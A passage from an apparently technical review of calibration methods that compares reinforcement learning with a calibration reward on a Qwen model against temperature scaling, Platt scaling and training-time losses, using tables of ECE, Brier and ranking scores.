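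Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They compared the trained model with corrections learned after ordinary reinforcement learning, including a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer was right, and a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the first model's internal activity as input. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

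| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA: ECE | Brier | Ranking | Six other tasks: ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary training, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary training, second model | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
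| Training with the calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy only slightly on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%). Its advantage over the second model was small on HotpotQA but clearer on the six other tasks, especially in ranking (0.68 against 0.58). An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high.

On mathematics problems, the second model matched the model trained with the calibration reward on ECE (both 0.10) and had a better ranking score (0.78 against 0.67). Fine-tuning the calibration-reward model on 500 example analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning raised its ranking score to 0.78 and lowered its ECE to 0.08, but cut its accuracy on other tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

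The main experiments did not include temperature or Platt scaling, which would have been a demanding test. A model that always stated a confidence of 63%, its accuracy on HotpotQA, would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of $0.63 \times 0.37 = 0.23$. Most of the improvement in Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21 is therefore possible without any information about individual questions. Token probabilities gave the best ranking of the HotpotQA answers but were badly overconfident, an error that Platt scaling is well suited to correct. Platt scaling fitted on a few hundred held-out answers might have matched the calibration reward on HotpotQA, though probably not on the other tasks.

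The reward itself does not need a held-out set, because the model's own answers to the training questions serve as test cases. This works as long as the model is about as accurate on those questions as on new ones. If it memorised the answers, it would learn to report too much confidence, just as a temperature fitted on training data would be too low.

A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the correctness reward and the Brier score and also uses confidence stated in the model's reasoning before the final answer.

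### What each approach costs

The table compares four approaches, using figures from the experiments above. The ranking row concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | Temperature scaling | Penalty or modified loss | Refine, then calibrate | Reward for stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data withheld | A calibration set | A validation set to choose the strength | One set for stopping and scaling | None for the reward itself |
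| Training runs | One | One per strength tried | One | One |
| Extra cost per prediction | Almost none | None | Almost none | 249 tokens instead of 92 on HotpotQA |
| Accuracy | Unchanged | From 3 points higher to 14 lower | From 0.2 points lower to 0.5 higher | 0.9 points lower on HotpotQA |
| Ranking of inputs | Unchanged with two classes | Can blur easy and hard cases | Stopping rule favours separation | Much better than ordinary stated confidence |
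| Changed data | Often too weak a correction | Mixed results | Not tested in these experiments | Better than the alternatives, but ECE still 0.21 |

Most of the extra tokens for language models come from a written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip this analysis, its answers averaged 113 tokens and its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Using the second model adds no tokens to the answer, but it means running another model of the same size.

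The case for post-hoc recalibration is strongest when a network already separates the classes well. Berta and colleagues note in *CalArena* that it needs only the network's probabilities, so a hospital can apply it to a model it bought and cannot retrain. If the patients change, the hospital can fit a new temperature on recent cases in seconds. Changing the loss requires retraining the network. *h-calibration* (2025), a paper on recalibration, states that most methods that change the loss also lack guarantees tied directly to calibration error.

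The case for training-time methods is strongest when a model's confidence contains too little information to correct. The stated confidence of the ordinarily trained Qwen model had a ranking score of 0.50, so recalibrating it could have produced little more than the model's average accuracy. Training-time methods are also attractive when there are no labelled examples similar to the cases the network will be used on. Mukhoti and colleagues tested how well the predictive uncertainty of a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The ranking score was 0.62 with log loss and 0.91 with focal loss, and temperature scaling changed neither by more than 0.02. But a wide ResNet scored 0.97 with log loss and 0.98 with focal loss, so the benefit depends heavily on the network.
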